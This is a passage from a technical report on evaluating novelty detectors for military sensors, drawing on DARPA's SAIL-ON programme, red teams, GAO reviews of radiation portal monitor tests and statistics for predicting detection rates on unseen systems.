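DARPA separated testers from developers in its SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. The programme covered AI agents, which are programs that act in a game or simulation, rather than sensors. According to DARPA's web page *SAIL-ON*, the agency started the programme because AI has difficulty with changing conditions, such as an adversary's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain.

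*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked. It is an insiders' account, written by a group that includes the programme's original manager and leaders of participating teams. Six teams built software that generated novelties, each for one or more settings such as Monopoly, Angry Birds or image recognition. Ten other teams built the agents. A "firewall" kept the novelties from the agents' designers, and every agent was tested in several settings, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one test. DARPA also preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that picked from a long list written in advance.

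The programme sorted novelties into eight types. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a simulated air strike, in which an AI-controlled fighter must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each type.

| Type of novelty | Example in the air strike |
|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town lies near the target |
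| Agents | A launcher's missiles fly further |
| Actions | A launcher becomes mobile |
| Relations | A launcher stands in more difficult terrain |
| Interactions | A compromised sensor sends the fighter false data |
| Rules (later "environment") | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| Goals | A launcher hunts the fighter instead of guarding the store |
| Events | An enemy fighter appears halfway through |

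A red team for a sensor could use the list to check whether all its ideas are of one type, but it would have to drop the rows that its detector could not pick up. A launcher whose missiles fly further may look exactly as it did before, so a detector that examines radar images may have nothing to flag. Only a detector that follows behaviour over time would pick up changed goals.

The agents' designers also knew the list of novelty types, because DARPA required them to revise it jointly with the teams that generated the novelties. SAIL-ON therefore hid the individual novelties but not their types, which an enemy would also hide.

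### How SAIL-ON measured detection

Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who built the Monopoly simulator, describe the procedure for that game in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. In each trial, the agent plays a series of games, starting under the normal rules. At a point that its designers don't know, the evaluators introduce a novelty, such as a third die, and keep it for all remaining games. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed. Because dice make single results unreliable, the evaluators repeat the trial several times for each novelty. They had 45 to 50 novelties and kept the software that generated them private, but published a separate generator for practice.

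The main detection measure was the share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent signaled only after the novelty appeared. Evaluators also counted the games that passed before the signal and the trials with false alarms. To see whether the agent coped with the novelty, they compared its performance after the novelty appeared with an ordinary agent's performance before it.

A radar tester should be careful about copying the main measure, because it mixes false alarms with detection. Suppose a trial has 100 games, the novelty arrives after 50, and an agent gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal games. If the alarms are independent, the agent avoids a false alarm in the first 50 games in only 61 per cent of trials, so even perfect detection would score 61 per cent. An agent that signalled at random in 1 per cent of all games would score 24 per cent without detecting anything. An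 agent that always waited until the last game to signal would be correct in nearly every trial, so the delay matters too. For a sensor that receives 10,000 normal inputs a day, reporting the false-alarm rate and the detection rate separately is clearer.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues published an independent evaluator's results for their Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). The agent did best on most measures. Each cell below gives the share of correctly detected trials, first for their agent and then for the best competitor. The evaluator assigned the difficulty levels.

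| Kind of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 75% / 20% |
| New classes, such as a new type of property | 40% / 20% | 47% / 20% | 48% / 24% |
| Changed representation, such as the order of properties | 52% / 3% | 32% / 13% | 32% / 20% |

The agent did best on novelties in attributes. Its designers had programmed it to track attributes such as rents and the odds of each dice roll. They didn't know which ones would change, but they had guessed the right sort of quantity to track. The agent missed about half or more of the novelties of the other two kinds.

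The agent detected new classes labelled hard slightly more often than those labelled easy. The difference could be chance, since there were only about 30 trials per cell, judging by the percentages, but there is no sign in these results that the hard classes were harder to detect. Holder and colleagues report that the programme found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance. A red team's "hard" label is therefore an opinion, and the tester should not weight the results by it.

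Detecting a novelty and coping with it turned out to be different abilities. The agent detected 32 per cent of the hard changes of representation but won 82 per cent of its games under them, compared with 76 per cent under the normal rules, so some novelties evidently did not hurt its play. A red team should therefore record whether each anomaly causes the classifier or the crew to make a mistake.

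Some of the programme's safeguards depended on trust. Kejriwal and Thomas write that evaluation always needs some good faith, because an agent could detect a novelty from a quirk in the software instead of from the game. An acceptance test with a contract at stake can't depend on good faith. The tester should give red-team recordings the same file format, length and labelling as normal ones, and mix the two at random.

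Holder and colleagues consider secrecy essential, but say that it made results difficult for outside reviewers to verify. In a military test, the red team could give an auditor sealed descriptions of its anomalies beforehand, so that someone could check the results later without revealing the anomalies to the developer.

### The military simulator

Chadwick and colleagues also proposed generating military novelties in graded steps. They suggested drawing a missile's range from normal distributions with means of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres for the easy, medium and hard versions, and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3. With these figures, a hard missile would have a shorter range than a medium one about one time in ten. They began with fixed values instead, which avoid the overlap but give only three points to test. They also considered some changes too small to matter, such as a missile that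 flies 51 kilometres when the agent expects at most 50. A red team and a tester should agree on such a limit before the test, or they will argue afterwards about whether an undetected change counts against the detector.

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, tested an agent called HYDRA in a strike mission of this sort. HYDRA predicts how a mission will end, compares the prediction with what happened, and revises its model of the world if the difference is too large. Each campaign had 20 missions, with a novelty introduced at a randomly chosen mission. In the more detailed simulator, HYDRA detected 94 to 100 per cent of the novelties, depending on the type. The false positive rate was zero for two of the four types, 22 per cent for longer-range missiles and 17 per cent for tougher targets. In a simpler simulator,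 HYDRA detected every novelty with no false positives.

These figures look much better than those for Monopoly, but the test was less independent. Four of the researchers had also co-written the paper by Chadwick and colleagues that set out the novelties. The four novelties in the detailed simulator were a longer missile range, a tougher target, severe weather and a protected site. HYDRA could revise only a few features of its model, which its developers had chosen by hand, and these included one for each of the four novelties. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA had no advance knowledge of the novelty, but a developer who knows the likely novelties can build that knowledge into the agent's design.

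Two other details weaken the result. For the protected site, HYDRA received a simulated news report after the mission saying that something had gone wrong, so detection required little skill. The scoring also seems to have been more lenient than in Monopoly, where a false alarm before the novelty makes the trial a failure. If the 22 per cent refers to campaigns, the score for longer-range missiles under that rule would have been at most 78 per cent, instead of 100.

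HYDRA sometimes detected a novelty but misidentified it. When advanced enemy aircraft appeared in the simpler simulator, HYDRA often concluded that the missiles had a longer range. It then chose a new route that also happened to avoid the aircraft. A detector that raises a correct alarm for the wrong reason may fail when the next anomaly is slightly different, so a red team should build variants of any anomaly that the detector catches.

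### A red team without experts

The people who built the SAIL-ON tests were specialists in AI. The US Air Force instead used people with no prior knowledge of the system they were studying in its Space Countermeasures Hands-On Program (Space CHOP), which looked for weaknesses in military space systems. *Group chops away at space system's weaknesses* (Kleiman, 2006) describes a typical mission, in which four junior officers, usually with degrees in engineering or physical science, spent about four months on one system. They worked from public sources such as the internet and libraries, and could also try to talk people into revealing information. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports three or four such missions a year.

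The programme's managers set strict rules for each mission and informed the security offices concerned. The system's owner received a briefing halfway through and, at the end, a classified report and a list of the public documents that the officers had found.

The managers chose newcomers to avoid "mirror imaging", the tendency of professional analysts to assume that an enemy will act as they would. They also formed a new team for each mission so that nobody would bring habits from the last one. The same reasoning applies to novelty detectors. An experienced radar engineer may never consider a crude launcher built on a farm vehicle, because no competent army in the engineer's experience would field one.

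There is little evidence that newcomers work well. Kleiman writes that the officers usually exposed weaknesses, but gives no figures and does not compare the officers with experts who had the same time and sources. Kleiman also wrote the article for the public affairs office of the laboratory that oversaw the programme. American officers with technical degrees have much in common with American analysts, even if they know nothing about satellites. The programme's head said that it complemented traditional vulnerability analysis and did not replace it.

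Newcomers building anomalies for a novelty detector would need practical help because they have to produce recordings, not just a report. They could spend the first months designing anomalies from public sources, then give the designs to a workshop to build. The workshop's engineers should know the sensor but have no say in what to build, because if they could reject designs as unrealistic, they would bring back the assumptions the newcomers were meant to avoid.

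### Contractors who rehearsed with the test materials

Tests of radiation portal monitors in the United States show what can go wrong when developers see the examples before the test. Trucks drive between these border-security sensors at ports so that officers can find smuggled nuclear material. The monitors under test were meant to identify known materials, not detect novelties, but the testers faced a similar problem because smugglers choose what to hide and how to hide it.

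The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of the Department of Homeland Security, wanted to spend up to $1.2 billion on a new type of monitor that could tell nuclear material from harmless radioactive cargo such as ceramic tiles. It tested three contractors' models in Nevada in early 2007. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (Aloise and Rhodes, 2007) is testimony about those tests that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gave to Congress. Before the formal tests, the detection office had held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals", in which contractors collected data and adjusted their software. Almost all the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations, were the same as in the rehearsals.

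The harmless cargo meant to mask the nuclear material was also too weak to challenge the monitors properly. Laboratory experts had warned of this months earlier, but the office said it could not obtain stronger materials before its deadline. Aloise and Rhodes concluded that the test methods were biased in the monitors' favour.

Sandia National Laboratories had meanwhile run separate tests with 12 combinations of materials that differed from those in the official tests. These tests came closest to using a red team, because neither the contractors nor the operators knew what each container held. But GAO found that they were not entirely blind, because some of the nuclear materials were also used every day to calibrate the monitors.

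Sandia reported that it had seen no sign of data manipulation and that the office's assessment was not biased. GAO replied in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) that the method was biased. Both positions can hold, because a tester can honestly record the results of a rehearsed test and still overstate how well the monitor would do on unrehearsed material.

GAO also criticised how the office had reported another set of tests from 2007, which had between one and ten runs each. GAO noted that a monitor that identifies a material in five out of five runs may still have a true success rate as low as about 60 per cent. The same warning applies when a detector flags all five anomalies that a red team has built.

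### More independent tests and mixed results

The office changed its procedures for the next round in 2008. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009), the test plan kept contractors out of the formal runs, and officials no longer rehearsed with the threat objects. GAO found the 2008 results more credible, but they were mixed. The new monitors were better than the old ones at detecting certain nuclear materials behind light shielding, but the advantage shrank when the shielding was slightly heavier or lighter.

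A trial at a working port then revealed a different fault. The new monitor sent more vehicles for a second inspection than the existing equipment did, so border officials suspended the trial after two weeks. Only testing with ordinary traffic could reveal this, which is a good reason to test for false alarms in the field however good the red team is.

In February 2010 the Secretary of Homeland Security dropped the new monitors for the first inspection of cargo and pursued them only for the second. The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) supported that decision. The monitors had done better than the existing system on some shielded uranium, but worse when harmless radioactive cargo masked the nuclear material.

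Nobody measured how much the rehearsals raised the 2007 scores, and the 2008 round differed in too many ways for a simple comparison to show it. A tester with a red team can measure this effect by showing the developer a random half of the team's designs, letting the developer adjust the detector, and then comparing the detection rates for the two halves.

Even the improved tests covered few possibilities. Sandia had found in 2007 that performance varied with the composition of the plutonium and recommended testing other compositions, but in 2008 the office still tested weapons-grade plutonium and not reactor-grade. An independent team's discovery is of little use if the people who plan the next test can ignore it, so the contract should require a written answer to each weakness a red team finds.

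The National Research Council objected to averaging over test cases as well. In its invented example, a monitor always identifies uranium behind up to 12 centimetres of iron, but does so in only 67, 33 and 0 per cent of runs at 16, 20 and 24 centimetres. With six runs at each of the four lower thicknesses and nine at each of the three higher ones, the average over all runs is 65 per cent. Giving each thickness equal weight makes it 71 per cent. Another nine runs at 24 centimetres would lower the average over all runs to 55 per cent for the same monitor. A red team naturally spends most of its attempts where a detector is weak, so its overall detection rate depends as much on the team's choices as on the detector.

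The Council recommended building a computer model of the sensor, checking it with physical tests, and using it to choose the next ones. A red team could use such a model to decide which few anomalies to build. If the model's output doesn't match the recording, the difference is worth investigating even when the detector raises an alarm.

### What a red team cannot supply

A red team has only its own side's technology, so it can't build a component that only an enemy knows how to make. It may also share the developers' beliefs about what is worth building. Technology is less of a limit when the novelty is a tactic. Chadwick and colleagues list the surprises that NATO met in its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, and one was that air-defence crews controlled their radar emissions. If someone had thought of it, a red team could have staged that with equipment NATO already had.

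A red team's successes also don't show how common a weakness is. Suppose detector A misses one plausible launcher design in a thousand, but an engineer can easily guess which one, while detector B misses 30 per cent of plausible designs, with no pattern to them. If a red team builds ten versions of the design that defeats A, it will report a detection rate of zero for A and about 70 per cent for B. Yet A is far better against an enemy who knows nothing about the detectors and chooses a launcher design for other reasons, and worse only against an enemy as well informed as the red team. The official has to decide which enemy is more likely, because the red team's score doesn't measure that.

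Like other stand-ins, red-team anomalies no longer test how a detector handles surprise once its developers have seen them. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically released small sets of used novelties to help developers while keeping the rest hidden. With 48 novelties, releasing six after each of three evaluations would leave 30 hidden. Radar anomalies are harder to replace than Monopoly rules because someone may have to build a vehicle. When a developer claims to have fixed a weakness, a red team, preferably a different one, should build a variant of the anomaly instead of reusing the original.

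Despite these limits, a red team can refute a claim that no number of passed tests could prove, such as that a detector will flag every new type of tracked launcher. One launcher that the detector reliably misses is enough, even if the team chose it unfairly or such launchers are rare. The tester only has to confirm that the launcher falls within the claim and that the sensor and detector were set up as agreed.

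The wording of the claim determines how much one failure can prove. A claim that a detector will catch 80 per cent of new launcher types on average allows for some misses. If the detector caught only five of ten types drawn at random, the claim would be in serious doubt, because a detector that met it would do so badly only about 3 per cent of the time. But a red team doesn't draw its types at random, so a detector that meets the claim could still miss five of the team's ten. An official who wants misses in a red team's test to count against the claim should ask for a minimum detection rate for each launcher type, and let the team choose the types.

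## From stand-in scores to a statement about an unseen system

By now a tester may have detection rates for withheld vehicles, simulated launchers and red-team designs, but an official wants to know how often the detector will flag a system that is in none of those sets.

The invented example below shows how to work out an answer. The threshold flags 1 per cent of normal images. The tester has images of eight families of new vehicles, 500 per family, and the contract requires a detection rate of at least 0.80 for each family.

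| Family | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

### Counting families instead of images

The detector flagged 3,345 of the 4,000 images, a pooled rate of 0.836. If the images were independent, the standard error would be √(0.836 × 0.164 / 4,000), or about 0.006, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.825 to 0.848. No family in the table has a rate near that interval, since six are at 0.90 or above and two are far below. A reader who saw only the pooled result would conclude that the detector catches new vehicles about 84 per cent of the time, to within about one percentage point.

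The narrow interval, 0.825 to 0.848, would be right if the detector were only ever to meet these eight families, in equal numbers. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that the ordinary standard error suits a sample drawn at random from the whole population of interest, while the larger, clustered one assumes that the population contains groups missing from the sample. The analyst cannot tell from the data which is the case and has to know it from elsewhere. An unseen system is by definition a family missing from the sample, so the clustered standard error applies here.

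The tester should therefore start from the eight rates. Their mean is 0.836, as before, but their standard deviation is 0.230, so the standard error of the mean is 0.230/√8, or 0.081, which is 14 times the pooled figure. The confidence interval for the average over all such families runs from 0.64 to 1, the highest possible rate.

Another way to see the loss is to ask how many independent images the 4,000 are worth. With m images per family and a correlation of ρ between the results within a family, the usual approximation is

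effective sample size = number of images / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies this to 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which are equivalent to about 48 independent segments if the correlation is 0.6. In the eight-family example, ρ is about 0.37, so the divisor is about 185 and the 4,000 images are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. Taking 5,000 images of each family instead of 500 would still give about 22. Because ρ is rarely known precisely, *Model validation in machine learning* considers it safer to use the number of independent units as the sample size, which here is eight. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about tests of language models, describes the limiting case, in which results within a group are perfectly correlated and the whole group counts as one observation.

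Even a count of eight is too high if some of the families share a source. If three came from one simulator, the tester would do better to count those three as one, which gives six.

### Predicting the rate for the next family

A confidence interval for the average does not say where one new family is likely to fall. That takes a prediction interval. NIST's *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives the general formula for the mean of several new observations. For a single new family it becomes

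mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of families and s is the standard deviation of their rates. The 1 under the root stands for the variation of the next family around the average, and 1/k for the uncertainty about the average itself. The multiplier t is 2.365 for eight families, larger than the familiar 1.96 because the tester has had to estimate s from only eight values. The result is

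0.836 ± 2.365 × 0.230 × √1.125 = 0.836 ± 0.578

The interval runs from 0.26 to 1.41, but no rate can exceed 1, so in effect it runs from 0.26 to 1. More images per family would hardly narrow it, because the chance error from having only 500 per family accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variance between the rates. More families would narrow it somewhat, but even with an unlimited number and the same spread, the lower end would rise only to about 0.39.

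Medical statisticians met this problem when they combined trials that disagreed. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compared eight real trials that agreed with one another and 80 invented ones that disagreed widely. Both sets gave the same average effect and standard error, though a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them. Similarly, a rival detector whose true rate was 0.836 for every family would have the same pooled result as the one above, but its prediction interval for the next family would run from about 0.79 to 0.88. An official who saw only the two averages would have no reason to prefer the rival.

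The formula assumes that the rates follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of detection rates. They crowd together near 1 and tail off below, as in the table, and the assumption therefore produces an impossible upper end of 1.41. One remedy is to convert each rate p to its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which has no upper limit, apply the formula there and convert back. The interval then runs from 0.13 to 0.999. The change of scale alone halves the lower end from 0.26 to 0.13, so neither figure is reliable to two decimal places. A larger sample does not make the bell-curve assumption more accurate. Averages tend towards a bell curve as the sample grows, but a single future observation keeps the distribution it had, according to course notes from WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts.

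The "95 per cent" is an average over all the intervals that a method would produce, so this particular interval may contain more or less than 95 per cent of future families. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated the available methods with between 3 and 100 studies. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly everything but some cover much less, and an analyst with only one interval can't tell which kind it is.

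The tester can also avoid assuming a bell curve by using the same argument that limited false alarms in a thirteenth exercise. If the next family is exchangeable with the first eight, the chance that it scores below all of them, and so below 0.35, is 1 in 9, or 11 per cent. With 19 tested families, the chance that the next one scores below all of them would fall to 1 in 20. The argument doesn't show how far below the lowest score the next family might fall. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied the related problem of predicting one new observation from a new group. Their simplest method that carries a guarantee and suits groups of unequal size needs at least 39 groups before a two-sided 95 per cent interval excludes any value, however many observations each group has.

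All of this depends on exchangeability, which Higgins and colleagues describe as a judgement that the effects will differ, though the analyst can't say beforehand which will be larger. That judgement fails if a known characteristic matters. Suppose families G and H are the only two with angled, radar-scattering surfaces, and intelligence analysts expect the secret launcher to have them too. The launcher then belongs with G and H, whose average is 0.485. A prediction interval based on two families is so wide that it covers every possible rate, so the detector has hardly been tested on the kind of vehicle that matters.

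### Why 29 families, all passed

An official may prefer a claim about most families to a prediction about one. A family counts as passed if the detector meets the required 0.80 on it. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of such families would pass, the tester needs 29 families and no failures. If only 90 per cent would pass, the chance of 29 passes in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. With 28 families the chance is 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent allowed.

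NASA uses the same number. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that inspectors of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they have a 90 per cent chance of finding a crack of a given size. One approved way to show this is to test at least 29 specimens with such flaws. When a result is marginal, the inspectors may add new specimens but may not measure the old ones again. This follows the same principle as counting families instead of images.

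The eight-family test falls well short of this standard. Six passes out of eight support only the claim that at least 40 per cent of such families would pass. Eight passes would have raised that figure only to 69 per cent. A tester who gets one failure can continue, but needs 46 families in total to make the original claim.

Good detectors will also often fail this standard. A detector that would pass 95 per cent of all families has only a 23 per cent chance of passing 29 in a row. Few programmes could find 29 independent families of military vehicles, so most reports will have to make a weaker claim. The NASA guidebook offers a method that needs only about ten flawed specimens, but it requires the signals to follow a bell curve, and the rates in the example plainly don't.

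### An enemy does not draw at random

Even 29 passes provide little evidence about the next enemy system. Testers used the families they could find, rather than drawing them at random from everything an enemy might build. Even if they had drawn at random, metal fatigue produces cracks without regard to how anyone will look for them, while an enemy is free to pick from the systems that were not tested.

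On the first gap, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that even a perfect test score places no limit on the failure rate in service without some assumption that links the test set to the field. The paper concerns tests designed to make AI models produce harmful output, but the argument applies to any test. Suppose that all of a detector's misses belong to one type of vehicle, which almost never appears in the test set but makes up nearly everything in the field. The detector then passes the test and fails in use. Kaur's result is the statistical counterpart to the earlier proofs that no detector catches every novelty.

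Simple arithmetic shows the size of the second gap. Suppose the 29 passes correctly indicate that the detector would meet the required standard on 90 per cent of possible designs. An enemy who picks one design at random then has a 10 per cent chance of picking one on which the detector falls short. An enemy who captures a copy of the same detector, tries 20 random designs on it and fields the one it misses most has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one such design (1 − 0.9²⁰).

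An enemy does not need a captured copy of the detector to evade it. A launcher shaped to return less radar energy may also lack the features that made the stand-ins look strange. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) raise a similar objection to applying engineering safety methods to terrorism, because terrorists gather information and study their options before deciding what to do. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* also found that event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack, are insufficient by themselves against intelligent adversaries.

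Analysts could weight the average by how likely they think each family is, but an enemy could exploit those weights. Suppose they give family H a weight of 2 per cent and the other seven 14 per cent each. This raises the average from 0.84 to 0.89, but an enemy who learns or guesses the weights has a new reason to build something like H. Brown and Cox point out that such an estimate can be self-defeating, and less accurate than a random guess, if the adversary uses it. The weights may still be useful for deciding what to test next, if they stay secret.

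A red team's campaign is better evidence here than a random sample, because the team also selects designs for being missed. Kaur treats a whole campaign as one trial, since each attempt depends on the result of the last, so a hundred failed attempts by one team do not count as a hundred independent passes. The strength of the evidence from a fruitless campaign depends on how well the team tells bad detectors from good ones. If the team would find a serious gap in 90 per cent of bad detectors and 10 per cent of good ones, finding nothing cuts the odds that the detector is bad by a factor of nine. If the figure for good detectors were 85 per cent instead, the factor would be only 1.5. A tester can estimate the percentage for bad detectors by setting the team to work on a detector with a known weakness. The percentage for good detectors is harder to estimate, since nobody can be sure that a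 detector is good.

### The average, the worst family and the margin

The average of 0.836 is the right summary for an official who expects many new systems, drawn in much the same way as the test families. This expectation is reasonable for civilian vehicles entering a scene, but not for a threat.

If an enemy can choose only among these eight families and knows the rates, the right figure to use is the worst family's rate, 0.35. Otherwise that rate is not a lower limit, as the 1 in 9 chance already shows. Using the worst rate also penalises suppliers who test more families. A supplier who tests three of the eight, picked at random, has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding both G and H and reporting a worst rate of at least 0.90. Officials can therefore compare worst rates only between detectors tested on the same families.

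A sensitivity analysis estimates how much the real threat would have to differ from the test families before the detector failed the requirement. Suppose the novelty scores within each family follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A family's average score must then be 0.84 above the threshold to reach the required detection rate of 0.80. Family D's detection rate of 0.95 puts its average 1.64 above the threshold, which leaves a margin of 0.80. The table shows what happens if the real threat resembles one of the test families but its scores are lower by a fixed amount.

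| Drop in score | Families that still meet 0.80 | Average rate | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 8 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0 of 8 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The tester then has to interpret the drop in physical terms. If halving the brightness of the vehicle's pixels lowers scores by 0.5, and switching simulators lowers them by 0.3, an engineer can judge whether a launcher built to scatter radar energy might lower them by 1. A margin of 0.80 looks small compared with such drops.

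The analysis can also vary the assumed mix of threats. Families A to F average 0.953, and G and H average 0.485. The overall average stays at 0.80 or above if no more than about a third of new systems resemble G and H, compared with a quarter in the test. An intelligence analyst can judge whether the real share is likely to exceed a third without knowing any statistics.

Robust training methods fix a distance from the training data in advance and train for the worst distribution within it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as excessively pessimistic. A sensitivity analysis instead finds the distance at which the requirement fails. People who know the threat must then judge whether the enemy could go that far. The analysis covers only the kinds of difference that the tester thought to vary.

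### Testing on systems that appeared later

None of these calculations checks whether stand-ins predict anything. The most direct check uses history, since every system now in the threat library was once unknown:

1. Choose a past date and gather only the normal data, training outliers and pretrained networks that existed then.
2. Train the detector, set its threshold, measure it on the stand-ins available at that date, and write down the prediction interval for the next family.
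3. Run the same detector, at the same threshold, on each type of system that first appeared after the date.
4. Compare the later rates with the prediction, and repeat the exercise for other dates.

If the stand-ins averaged 0.84 and eight later types average 0.60, the difference is probably the best available estimate of how much the stand-in scores overstate this detector's performance. Later recordings will often come from a newer radar, so the tester also needs the usual control images of familiar vehicles.

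The check is unavoidably biased because the archive includes only those later systems that somebody managed to record, perhaps because their owner exported or paraded them. The best-hidden systems are still missing. The recorded systems were also designed before the detector existed, so their designers could not have tried to evade it. The check therefore measures how well stand-ins predict ordinary technical change rather than an enemy's deliberate response.

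No published study seems to have done this for a military novelty detector. The nearest examples come from software that tells AI-generated pictures from real ones. The task differs because developers train such software on known fakes, but each image generator makes a natural family with a known release date. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023) ordered generators by release date, trained on those available up to each point and tested on the later ones. Detection was better than chance on the later generators, but it got worse the longer after the training cutoff they were released. *AI-GenBench* (2025) made this a standard test with 36 generators. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) argues for testing in release order over the common practice of withholding generators without regard to date, which can let a developer train on new technology and test on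 old.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) comes closest to the check on a frozen detector. It ran existing detectors, without further training, on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and a similar number of authentic images matched by year. The detection rate fell each year for every detector, while the false-alarm rate stayed fairly stable. A unit that monitored only false alarms would have missed the decline. However, some of the detectors were newer than many of the images, so this was not a clean test of frozen detectors.

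Another comparison shows how much results can depend on the detector. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five detectors on the same data, used a picture collection from 2024 to choose which trained version of each to keep, and tested them on 33 generators. The table gives the AUROC. The figures for older generators were calculated from the published averages and may be off by about 0.002.

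| Detector | 12 generators released by June 2024 | 14 released after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FOX (the paper's own) | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.976 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| RINE | 0.849 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.813 | 0.825 |

Results on the older generators predicted the detectors' ranking on the newer ones fairly well, but not their scores. DINO-MAC's score fell by 0.12, while SPAI's rose slightly. DINO-MAC and B-Free swapped places, so a buyer who chose DINO-MAC on the older results would have had the worse of the two a year later. The newer generators came after the collection used to choose versions, but the researchers may have known about them while developing FOX, and that knowledge may have influenced its design. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) is stricter. It allows no retraining or threshold adjustment before the test on the newer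 generator, and a radar tester should adopt the same rule.

A few researchers have compared stand-ins directly with real anomalies. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) used synthetic anomalies to choose between detectors, and the choices were competitive with those based on real anomalies. The synthetic images resembled the real anomalies when these were other species of flower. Results were worse for defects in manufactured goods, which overlapped with the normal data. A secret launcher on a familiar truck hull would probably overlap with the normal data too.

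### Predicting accuracy under changed conditions

Zang and colleagues' method for estimating error rates without labels belongs to a larger body of work on predicting a classifier's accuracy in new conditions. This work also involves forecasting performance on unfamiliar inputs, but it differs from novelty detection because the classes stay the same. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues tested ten prediction methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 when a method puts the models in exactly the right order. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

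The table shows some of the results, including those for two of the better methods. "Confidence" predicts accuracy from the share of inputs on which a classifier's confidence is above a learned threshold, and "agreement" predicts it from how often different models give the same answer.

| Change in the test data | Confidence | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs damaged by software (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
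| Objects on other backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays of ill female patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on artificial damage and often fail on natural changes. Their figures are a little less clear-cut, because only four methods were effective on the damaged version of ImageNet and only two on a smaller version of it. Still, earlier researchers had mostly tried these methods on sets that were among the easiest, which is a warning for anyone who validates a prediction with software-degraded radar images. The water-bird set is also relevant to radar, because classifiers had learned to associate such birds with water,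 much as the MSTAR networks learned from the ground around the vehicles. On that set, two of the ten methods came close to ranking the models in reverse.

These methods also used the new images and lacked only the labels, an advantage that no one testing for a secret system will have. They often failed even though they only had to rank models, not predict a rate. This is a reason to distrust any single number for an unseen system, though it does not prove that stand-ins predict detection equally badly.

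### A sentence for the test report

Kaur's template for reporting a test asks for the unit of trial, the exact counts, the correlation within groups and the claim that the design supports. A report on the eight-family test should give the table of rates, the margins and the judgement of exchangeability, with the name of whoever made it. Its main sentence should carry the condition along with the number, since readers will quote it alone:

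> At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of normal images, the detector flagged between 35 and 99 per cent of the images in each of eight independent families of new vehicles. Two families fell below the required 80 per cent. If the next family is exchangeable with these eight, there is a 1 in 9 chance that its rate will be lower than 35 per cent. The test cannot provide such a probability for a system that an enemy has chosen or designed to escape detection.

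## Deciding on acceptance and checking the detector in service

An official who has a report like this still has to decide whether crews may rely on the detector. US rules specify who must hold the test data but set no passing score, so the decision depends mostly on how the official judges the evidence.

### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It separates four datasets. Developers train on one, tune on another and share a third with the testers. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test dataset, from the developers. This dataset must share no instances with the other three, represent real operations and include out-of-distribution samples. The programme manager and the test organisations set up a "trusted agent" to help maintain it.

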